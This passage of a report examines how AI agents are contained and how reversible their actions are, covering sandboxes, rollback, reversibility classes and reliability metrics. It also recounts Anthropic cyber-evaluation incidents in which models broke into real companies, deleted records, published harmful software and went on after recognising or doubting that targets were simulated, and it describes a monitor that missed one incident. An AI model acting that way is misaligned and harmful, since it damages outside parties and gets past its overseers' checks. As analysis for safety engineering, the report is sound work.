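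Stronger isolation can also add little to the total time a task takes. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one virtual machine and the software that checks its requests in another, with hardware keeping the two apart. Across 12 tasks, the time spent on local work rose by 33 per cent, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but total time per task rose by only 7 per cent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Abdollahi and colleagues ran their prototype on a small development board and did not check whether the agents' answers were correct.

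The loss in completed work is larger. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on the same 89 tasks under increasingly strict rules. The agents first had full control of the computer, then lost administrator rights. Under the strictest rules, they could also reach only approved websites and change files only in certain folders. Every agent's success rate fell under the strictest rules, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16 to 167 per cent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest fall in success rate but the largest rise in cost.

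Seven of the tasks had become impossible because the rules forbade something the task itself required. Average success on the other 82 was:

| Rules | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 72.5% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% |
| Strictest rules | 65.1% |

Three-quarters of the loss therefore came from removing administrator rights, and the limits on files and the network added fairly little. Success dropped from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent on tasks where the rules blocked the standard solution, but barely changed on the 50 tasks where that solution still worked. An operator could use this to predict, before deploying an agent, how much a given restriction will lower its success rate.

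Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one by failing, and many ran out of time looking for another way to do the job. Agents that knew the rules in advance might have wasted less effort. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents but not how much harm the restrictions would prevent, so their results cannot show whether the restrictions were worthwhile.

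*SideKernel* (2026) put five sandboxes for coding agents through 23 tests of what an agent could still do inside them. Two passed 19 tests and the other three passed 12. One of the top two was SideKernel itself, which the paper introduces, but the gap suggests that some of the usefulness an agent loses in a sandbox comes from how the sandbox is built rather than from isolation itself.

### Effects that leave by permission

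An agent that books a flight has to pay the airline, and one that answers customers has to send them messages. If an effect stays inside the sandbox, the operator can usually undo it by deleting the container. Once the airline has been paid, deleting the container doesn't reverse the payment, and a refund depends on the airline.

Operators commonly use an allowlist, a list of destinations the agent may contact, to control what leaves a sandbox. Anthropic reported a case in which data left Cowork for a destination on the list, although the sandbox had worked as designed. The company concluded that allowing a destination gives the agent every function available there. For example, permission to contact an email provider to read messages may also let the agent send them.

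The remedy is to limit what the agent can do at each destination. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a checkpoint outside the virtual machine lets the agent upload its work to a code repository but refuses requests to delete a branch, a separate line of work stored there. A spending limit works the same way. If a bank lets an agent pay out at most £50 a day for 30 days, the agent cannot spend more than £1,500. This limit is fixed in advance and does not depend on the agent's accuracy, but it does not recover any money the agent spends.

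A sending limit also covers only the first step. An agent limited to 20 emails a day can write to no more than 20 addresses, but any recipient can forward the message to thousands of others. Under Lampson's looser rule, a confined program could call a second program only if the customer trusted the second program or confined it too. An agent's operator cannot confine the people who receive its emails, and often has no particular reason to trust them.

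Stronger isolation does not stop an agent from doing harm through channels it is allowed to use. Abdollahi and colleagues designed *Airlock* to keep enforcing its rules even if the agent took over its entire virtual machine, but their guarantees do not cover misuse of authorised remote services. Moon and Varshney likewise do not guarantee that what an agent writes is true. A checkpoint can confirm that a message is going to a permitted address, but not that the recipient will benefit from reading it.

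### Damage confinement in GoEX

Patil and colleagues, who designed GoEX in 2024, accepted that an agent with no credentials would be safe but much less useful. They also thought isolation was not enough, because users often want an agent to change their real computer or accounts, which a sealed container prevents.

GoEX limited the potential damage from irreversible actions mainly by withholding credentials. It searched the user's request for the name of a service and released only the key for that service, so a request to send a Slack message would not give the agent access to the user's bank. When the agent worked on files, GoEX restricted it to a folder the user had specified.

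Patil and colleagues acknowledged that this method was coarse. The Slack key kept the agent away from the bank, but did not by itself limit it to one message or one recipient. A more basic problem is that damage confinement works by withholding the power to do something irreversible, and sometimes the task requires that power, as when the agent's job is to send an email.

### An audit of agent frameworks

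Many developers build agents with a framework, ready-made software that connects an AI model to tools and memory. Whether an agent has limits may therefore depend on what its framework does by default. Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, examined three widely used frameworks against six principles of containment:

| Principle | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
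|---|---|---|---|
| Check planned actions before they run | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Limit each session's tools, rate of use and duration | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Check what enters long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Check data at every stage, not only on entry | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Verify messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Monitor for abnormal behaviour | Optional | Optional | Optional |

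None of the 18 entries was on by default. Developers could set up ten in some form, often with gaps, and the other eight were missing. Two people scored the frameworks separately and agreed closely (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Hossain and colleagues added two of the checks to a LangChain agent, and each took less than 0.2 milliseconds per call, so speed does not explain the missing defaults. Deciding what to allow is probably harder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure it for each new capability. A framework's makers cannot know which tools a hospital or a shop will need, but they could block everything until the developer chooses.

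Hossain and colleagues also tested a simulated agent that decided claims for welfare benefits. After false information entered the agent's memory, one version's overall accuracy fell only from 92.5 to 90 per cent, but wrongful refusals in the one region the information concerned rose from 25 to 87.5 per cent. An operator who watched only the average would probably have missed this. The wrongful refusals were errors, so the test does not show how correct actions can cause harm.

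The audit recorded whether each mechanism existed, not how well it worked, and frameworks may have changed since. Its principles also cover only part of containability. Limits on tools, rates and duration bound what an agent can do, and monitoring may help someone stop it in time, but none of the six principles requires that an action be reversible once it has taken effect. A framework could satisfy all six and still let an agent announce the correct price of a kettle to a million people with no way to undo the announcement.

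## Which of an agent's actions can be undone?

Whether an AI agent's action can be undone depends mostly on who controls the thing it changed. Engineers can undo most of what an agent does to the files and programs inside its own sandbox, sometimes within a few milliseconds. Once an effect has reached another company's computers or another person's inbox, the best remedy is usually compensation, and some effects have no remedy.

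### Restoration, compensation and no remedy

When bookkeepers find a mistake in a ledger, they leave the wrong entry in place and add another to offset it. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, compared this practice with how databases handle errors. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. Until the transaction is final, the database can cancel it and restore the old values, for example from a log. After that, only another transaction can change the result. Gray called a correction of this kind a compensating transaction, such as an employer paying the difference after underpaying someone.

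Gray also recognised "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, which nobody can undo. In Gray's illustration, Theseus unwinds a ball of string on the way into the Labyrinth and follows it back out after killing the Minotaur. The string is a log that lets him retrace his route, but it cannot bring the Minotaur back to life. Similarly, a complete log of an agent's emails shows what the agent sent and to whom, but it cannot unsend them.

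*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) limits restoration to things that only the system can change and that it can put back. This excludes payments to outsiders. The system can delay such a payment until it has safely saved the state that led to it, or it can compensate afterwards. Compensation produces a state that people treat as equivalent to the original, although it differs in detail. For example, a refunded customer has the same balance as before but two extra lines on the bank statement.

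### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) made compensation the basis of a recovery method for long database jobs. A long transaction holds on to parts of the database, so shorter transactions have to wait. The paper proposed splitting the job into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that it will either finish the whole sequence or run compensating transactions to amend the part that finished. Compensation may not restore the database to its original state, because other people may already have used the intermediate results.

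The same idea suits an agent that works through several outside services. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car. The customer has paid for two parts of a trip that cannot go ahead. RAC records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, it tries again if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse order and cancels the hotel and the flight.

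To do this, RAC needs pairs of actions in which one compensates for the other, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". The agent's developer can supply these pairs, or the tool's maker can include them in the tool's description. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to find them. If it still finds no compensating action, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption, but it is wrong for actions that have side effects and can't be undone, which matter most here. For example, an email tool with no matching "unsend" tool would be treated as having nothing to undo.

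Even when every step has an inverse, agents do not compensate reliably. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the booking system always refused the third booking, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, RAC succeeded in two of three attempts, and *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system that also brings sagas to agents, succeeded in one. Agents without either system failed every time. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every attempt failed, with or without these systems. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but nothing in these results suggests that a more capable model solves the problem.

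A saga runs its compensating actions only when a later step fails. If all three bookings succeed and the customer then discovers that the wedding is in a different month, the saga doesn't cancel the bookings, because no step failed.

### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a computer's state, and rollback means returning to it. Coding agents need both because they often try an approach that fails, then go back and try another. Saving the whole state each time is slow. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured two existing sandboxes that took about a second to save a checkpoint and about half a second to restore one.

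Most of that effort goes into copying unchanged data. In the coding runs Dong and colleagues examined, the average step altered about 12 per cent of a program's memory and 0.005 per cent of the files. DeltaBox therefore saves only the differences. It freezes the file layer that holds the latest changes and puts an empty layer on top, so it can go back by switching to an older set of layers. It also keeps a frozen duplicate of the running program and restores the program by starting a fresh copy from that duplicate. It restores the files and program together, since the program's memory might otherwise refer to files that no longer exist.

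Undoing anything inside the sandbox now adds almost no delay. A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, during which the agent is waiting for the AI model anyway, and a rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average.

DeltaBox restores only what it has saved. It has no copy of remote computers, so it cannot undo changes there, as Dong and colleagues state. If the agent has downloaded a software package, it can download the package again after a rollback. If it has written to a remote database, the change remains after the rollback, but the agent has no memory of making it. Reversing that change requires a mechanism outside the sandbox, such as a database's ability to cancel its own transactions.

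Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a simpler version for commands that change a project's files. The sandbox blocks commands on a list of destructive ones and lets read-only commands run as normal. Before any other command, it copies the whole project folder, and it puts the copy back if the command fails. It restored the folder in all 20 deliberate failures.

Yan reports an overhead of 14.5 per cent, but the published timings imply a higher figure. Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39 per cent. Most of the extra 1.8 seconds was spent copying a 250-megabyte folder. This delay may still be acceptable for an agent that works unattended.

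The more serious limitation is that Yan's sandbox restores the folder only if the command reports an error. A command that successfully overwrites the wrong file reports success, so the sandbox deletes the copy that could have repaired the damage. Yan also points out that a snapshot of local files cannot "un-send" a request to an outside service. If an agent rents a cloud server and a later check fails, a second request must shut the server down, which is compensation in Garcia-Molina and Salem's sense.

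### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi set out to label tools by how far someone could undo a successful call, so that software could decide when an agent needs permission. Their test for exact restoration has three conditions:

1. Someone has saved the earlier state in full.
2. The agent, or whoever it acts for, already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
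3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An agent may meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose it removes a colleague's access to a folder. A log may record exactly what the colleague's permissions were, but if only an administrator can grant access, the agent cannot restore them.

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4. They apply the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

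| Class | What someone can do after a successful call | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R0, no effect** | Nothing needs undoing | Act freely | 333 |
| **R1, restorable** | Restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
| **R2, compensable** | Reach an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| **R3, hard to recover** | Recover only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
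| **R4, irreversible** | Neither recall the effect nor compensate for it | Never act without a person's authorisation | 115 |

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57 per cent) are in the least recoverable class. This suggests that irreversible actions are an ordinary part of what these servers offer. The share of agents' actual changes that are irreversible could be higher or lower, because agents use some tools far more than others.

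A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it, so the software checks each call's details as well as the tool's name. It treats unrecognised calls as R4. A deployment can move a tool to R1 by saving the relevant state first, but the software must confirm that the copy exists before the call runs. The class of a call that discloses information to outsiders can never be lowered.

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance, and only Sufi has reviewed a sample of them. Sufi looked at 150 tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. An AI system had proposed 139 of the 148 ratings, which Sufi approved in batches. Waghmare and Sufi say that these results do not show independent agreement or measure accuracy.

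The sample included all 31 tools that the registry labelled R1, and the review moved 30 of them to less recoverable classes. If the review is more accurate than the registry, very few tools make changes that can be undone exactly. But the review also contained errors, and some of the differences come from how many side effects the reviewer chose to count.

### The replay of 2,158 runs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested having software use the classes to decide when an agent should stop and ask. In recordings of 2,158 runs of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two existing benchmarks, they counted the calls at which each policy would have paused the agent. In 949 of the runs, benchmark designers had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

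| When the agent has to ask | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Requests for approval in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| According to the five classes, with a check on data leaving the session | 29 | 1,904 |

The last policy looks much better than the second, with almost no added drawback, because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way for data to leave. That decision accounts for all 11 of the additional actions it paused. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the classes paused 18 actions, the same number as the simple rule about writing. The finer distinctions between classes added nothing to the improvement.

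The classes also did not reduce interruptions. Each of the two stricter policies would have required approval about 1.6 times per ordinary run, and only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded would have finished under the five-class policy without an approval request. Approval fatigue could affect these requests too. A replay cannot show whether it would, because nobody was there to answer the requests, and a refusal could have changed everything the agent did next.

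### Recovery that does further harm

Putting things back exactly as they were can destroy work someone else has done in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi showed this with test files that an agent edited and then restored, in some cases after a second person had made changes. They compared restoring the whole saved file with a merge, which is meant to remove only the agent's edit.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restoring the saved file | Merging |
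|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Recovers the original | Recovers the original |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file as it is |

In each case, all four files gave the same result. In the second and third rows, the saved copy was restored perfectly, so a test that only compared the file with its original version would have recorded a success. Similarly, in a database experiment, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but also removed the other person's row. Recall therefore has to mean removing the agent's effect, which is harder than restoring an earlier state.

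These were small synthetic tests of particular claims about undo. They did not involve two people writing at the same moment, and they cannot show how often recovery fails in real offices. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that their system reduces harm in actual use. Their software only classifies calls, and they wrote separate code to handle backups and merges in the experiments.

The same kind of loss has happened to real users. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a programmer who used the undo command in Aider, a coding agent, to reverse a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. In another product, Kilo Code, undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started.

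Agents also do harm when they try to recover from errors by themselves. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied cases where an agent's code fails after making some changes, and the agent rewrites the code and runs it again. In 143 such cases from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, 30 recoveries did something the task did not allow. The rate is about 24.6 per cent when weighted to match the full collection of runs, with a plausible range from 16 to 34 per cent.

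Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect, such as placing an order twice. Four deleted things the user had before the run, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. None of the 30 agents had repaired the damage by the end of the run. Most of the runs came from a few older or smaller models, so the rate may not apply to current ones.

Repeated effects are especially likely when an action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. If a payment goes through and the agent receives no confirmation, trying again charges the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 12 tasks in pairs, once normally and once with the confirmation removed. The agents completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost confirmation in the paired run only 46.7 per cent of the time. The main study used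 two small models, but tests on commercial models found the same kind of gap.

One remedy is to attach a unique reference to each request so that the receiving service can detect and ignore repeats. For a subscription renewal, this raised the recovery rate from 40 to 100 per cent. But it works only if the service checks the reference, which the operator may not be able to control. In six of the 12 tasks, nothing at the receiving end prevented duplicates.

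### GuardedAct's score

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, combine reach and reversibility in one number. Their system, GuardedAct, handles an AI model's suggestions for repairing a website or app that consists of many small connected services. Before a repair goes ahead, GuardedAct tries it on a simulated copy of the services and estimates its blast radius, *B*. This is the share of time for which each nearby service would perform badly, weighted by that service's traffic and added up. It then calculates what Cai and colleagues call rollback confidence:

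RC = 1 − (*B*/*B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs suggested for the current incident. The reversibility score, *r*, runs from 0 for an action that can't be undone to 1 for one that is easy to undo. Cai and colleagues set it from 30 hand-labelled past recoveries, giving 0.90 to reversing a configuration change and 0.10 to restarting a service. If RC is at least 0.6, the repair runs automatically; otherwise it goes to a person.

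| Repair | *r* | *B*/*B*max | RC | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a configuration change | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.95 | Runs |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Goes to a person |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.64 | Runs |
| A wholly irreversible repair | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 | Runs |

The first two rows show what one would hope for, since with the same reach, the repair that is easy to undo runs and the one that is hard to undo waits for approval. The last row is hypothetical, because none of GuardedAct's five types of repair has a score of zero, but it shows how the formula treats an action that nobody can undo. When *r* is 0, RC is 1 − *B*/*B*max, so the action still runs automatically whenever its reach is at most 0.4 of the largest.

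A repair can also run despite having the largest blast radius on the list. In that case, *B*/*B*max is 1 and RC equals *r*, so reversing a configuration change scores 0.90 and runs, however many services it disturbs.

Letting reversibility and blast radius compensate for each other makes some sense. Restarting a service that hardly anyone uses may be impossible to reverse, but it does little harm, and asking a person about every such case would waste their attention. But GuardedAct measures an action's blast radius relative to the other suggestions. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 2. If the most disruptive suggestion on the list has a radius of 4, the restart scores 0.55 and goes to a person. If the model adds a suggestion with a radius of 5, the same restart scores 0.64 and runs. A fixed ceiling on *B*, or a minimum value of *r* for actions above a certain size, would remove this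 problem.

GuardedAct reduced damage in tests. Cai and colleagues introduced five kinds of fault into a demonstration social network, 100 times each. When a model's repairs ran without checks, they harmed 25.6 per cent of the services that had been working. With GuardedAct the figure was 5.2 per cent, and the share of successful recoveries rose from 64 to 87.4 per cent. GuardedAct sent 35 per cent of actions to a person, so the improvement wasn't due to its automatic decisions alone. When someone needed to reverse a repair, the attempt failed one time in ten.

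### Undo for effects outside the machine

Products for running agents offer almost no way to compensate for an agent's effects on the outside world. Hapuarachchi, who also worked on RAC, examined public evidence about 38 systems that people use to run agents, most of them for programming. At least 34 described some way to undo changes to the agent's own files or state. None offered a way to compensate for effects on outside services. Three of 12 research systems had tested such compensation, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone relying on it in real work.

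Ordinary undo also had a poor record in public reports. Of 128 reports in which someone used a recovery feature on real work, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and 10 were unclear. Rollback worked fully in one report out of 15. These counts are not failure rates, because most of the reports came from pages where users complain about faults, and people seldom write in when undo works.

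Products could at least show users which of an agent's actions cannot be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an undo screen that shows which steps it can reverse or offset and marks those it cannot. Without this, a user might press "undo" and assume that everything had gone back to normal.

Researchers have given the problem little attention. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that carry information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any kind of rollback, the rarest capability in the survey. Some of the 27 only correct a stored fact or undo a half-finished job. The paper gives no separate figure for reversing effects on the outside world, but describes it as rarer still.

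One difficulty is knowing which actions to reverse. Suppose an agent has stored an out-of-date bank account number for a supplier and used it to pay five invoices. Correcting the number is quick, but finding the five payments requires a record that links each one to the number the agent used. Ding and colleagues found that the benchmarks for agents' actions do not check whether such a record exists. Even with a perfect record, the company would have to ask whoever now holds the account to return the money.

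## Do better-behaved agents do less damage when something goes wrong?

Better-behaved agents fail less often, but the damage they do when they fail depends largely on what they can reach and how soon someone stops them. In July 2026 it emerged that AI models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into the computers of real companies. One of those models had done better in behaviour tests than almost all of its developer's earlier models. These incidents are better evidence on whether good behaviour can replace limits on what an agent can affect. They can't settle what to think of an agent that does everything right, because behaviour failed as well as containment.

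### Accuracy and reliability

Rabanser and colleagues examined whether more accurate agents are also more dependable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

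Their twelve metrics cover four properties. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are. The team ran every task five times, reworded each instruction five ways and made tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time.

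The metric for consistent outcomes shows how far reliability can differ from accuracy. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)² for that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose one agent solves half of its tasks every time and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half the time. Both are 50 per cent accurate, but only the first agent's users can learn which tasks to give it.

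Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The overall score, which grew slowly, doesn't reflect this improvement because it leaves out safety. The drop in violations is good evidence that better models do less harm in routine work. However, it comes from simulated customer service, where an AI model judged the violations and the simulation limited how much harm an agent could do.

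### What the safety score misses

On τ-bench, the judge looked for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, missed identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the airline's policy. Each violation had a severity of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1.0 (high). Rabanser and colleagues then calculated two figures. Compliance, *S*comp, is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score, *S*harm, is one minus the average severity across the tasks that had one, counting only the worst violation in each task. They combined the two as:

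safety = 1 − (1 − *S*comp)(1 − *S*harm)

The first bracket is the likelihood of a violation and the second is its expected severity, so the score is one minus risk in the engineers' sense of likelihood times damage. Two very different agents can get the same result:

| | Rare, severe violations | More frequent, minor violations |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks with a violation** | 1% | 4% |
| **Severity of each** | 1.0 | 0.25 |
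| ***S*comp** | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ***S*harm** | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Safety score** | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In 1,000 tasks, the first agent would commit 10 violations of the worst kind and the second would commit 40 of the mildest kind. An airline would probably prefer the second agent, especially if the first sent passengers' records to strangers. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall average so that it would not hide rare catastrophes, but the safety score is also an average and can hide them too. They publish *S*comp and *S*harm separately, which mostly solves this problem.

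Even then, severity is capped at 1.0, so a high-severity violation counts the same whether it exposes one passenger's record or a million. The scale also doesn't separately measure whether the harm is reversible.

More importantly, an action that breaks no rule cannot lower the score, as with the announcement of the kettle's price. An agent that paid a million correct refunds within an hour would still score a perfect 1, even if the airline ran out of cash and could not get the money back.

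Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that reliability should also mean that an AI system's failures stay detectable, bounded in severity and recoverable. They say that average accuracy on a benchmark establishes none of these. They also recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's while restricting its access as if nobody trusted it. Such restrictions would apply to successful actions too, although the measures they propose are mostly about failure.

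### Claude Mythos Preview

AI developers call a model well aligned if it reliably acts as its developers and users intend and does not pursue harmful ends of its own. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) says that Claude Mythos Preview appears to be the best-aligned model the company had released. Yet it rates the overall risk from the model's own harmful actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

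These two judgements are compatible because Anthropic considers both how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Better alignment makes an attempt less likely. But Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, particularly at software engineering and cybersecurity, so it was better at getting around restrictions. Anthropic's staff also let it work more independently. It had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that the company considered. Anthropic says that limited access alone was not enough to rule out any of these actions.

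The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, relates Anthropic's analogy of a mountain guide in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because the experienced guide can take them on harder climbs. The analogy is helpful, but it leaves out the operator, who decides what the agent is allowed to do. An operator who gave a better-behaved agent the same access as its predecessor would benefit from its better behaviour. Much of the added danger comes from giving the agent more to do and checking it less often, as people tend to do once an agent has proved dependable.

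Anthropic's assessment is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the company gave no figures for how much the chance of an attempt had fallen or the chance of success had risen. The analysis excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, and it does not consider requests that the model carries out correctly but with effects nobody can limit. It therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a developer can improve an agent's behaviour and still end up with more risk.

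Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, citing the large increase in the model's capabilities. It instead gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In April, the model's better alignment did not outweigh the concern about its capabilities. The restriction limited who could use the model but not what it could affect in use, and Anthropic's own staff were already using it widely.

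The restriction on this class of model later changed. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the later models, reports that Claude Mythos 5 went first to selected partners, while the public got Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. In Anthropic's tests before release, Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than every other earlier Claude model, but it was also the model in the incident that later worried the company most.

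### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Developers test how well their models could carry out cyberattacks using simulated break-ins such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must get into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

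Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner for these tests. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products, because the tests were meant to measure the models' full capabilities.

| Model | Reach | Response to signs that the target was real |
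|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** (four runs) | One company, including several hundred rows of a live database; it also deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and went on |
| **Claude Mythos 5** (one run) | 15 outside systems ran harmful software that it had published; it then went further into one security company's systems | Considered that the internet might be real, decided it was simulated and went on |
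| **Internal research model** (one run) | It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 had the widest reach, most of it indirect. It published its software in a public library used by programmers, where anyone's computer could download it, and it had no information that the security company existed. A limit on which computers it could attack directly would not have covered everyone who downloaded the software. The library's own security system removed the software after about an hour, which prevented further downloads but did not help the 15 systems that had already run it.

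The research model also stopped only after the break-in. Stopping was valuable because it kept the damage from growing, but it did not undo the harm already done to the company. Even an agent that always stops once it recognises a mistake can do harm before then.

The earliest of these three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July. It found all three by the next day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally checked only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything. Anthropic began working with them on repairs up to three months after the incidents.

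A fourth incident took even longer to find. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The first search missed the relevant records, and Anthropic discovered them in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

The six runs in the original review were among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If an evaluator gave each of the six the highest severity and found no other violations, the formula Rabanser and colleagues use would produce a safety score of about 0.99996. Few people would guess from that score that three organisations had suffered break-ins. Some of the 141,006 runs may have had no working route to the internet, so the break-in rate among runs that did could have been much higher.

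### How Anthropic's explanation changed

At first, Anthropic regarded the incidents as mainly an operational failure. The models had done the kind of thing the exercise asked for and had good reason to think that everything they could reach was part of it. The company was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that had stopped, but it warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

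On this reading, the incidents came close to the case of an accurate agent whose effects nobody had limited. The models attacked as instructed, and the harm came from an open connection and from instructions that did not specify which systems were off limits. Someone arguing for containability as a separate requirement could have cited the incidents as strong evidence.

By the end of August, Anthropic was describing one failure of operational security and two of alignment. The alignment failures were that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic revised its July account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

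The new account is based partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. When the company made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

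The research model stopped its attack in the original run but continued it in most of the repeated runs, so Anthropic concluded that the original decision to stop may have been luck. The consistency metric is designed to expose this problem, since one good outcome is weak evidence of what an agent will do next time.

The revision weakens the incidents as evidence about accurate agents, because the models were behaving badly after all, but it doesn't weaken the case for limits. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also holds that models should behave properly even when isolation fails. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

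Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 each did so in roughly 30 per cent. If these rates applied to 1,000 runs with an open connection, better behaviour would prevent about 500 harmful runs and leave about 300. A closed connection, if it held, could prevent nearly all the harmful runs for any of the three models. Anthropic is cautious about the figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

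Some safeguards also depend on the agent's behaviour more than they appear to. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. One type checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage or recklessness after a run. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had wrongly reasoned that nothing real was at stake, and the monitor accepted that reasoning. Monitors that block actions during a run did better, and a closed network connection would have worked whatever the model had written.

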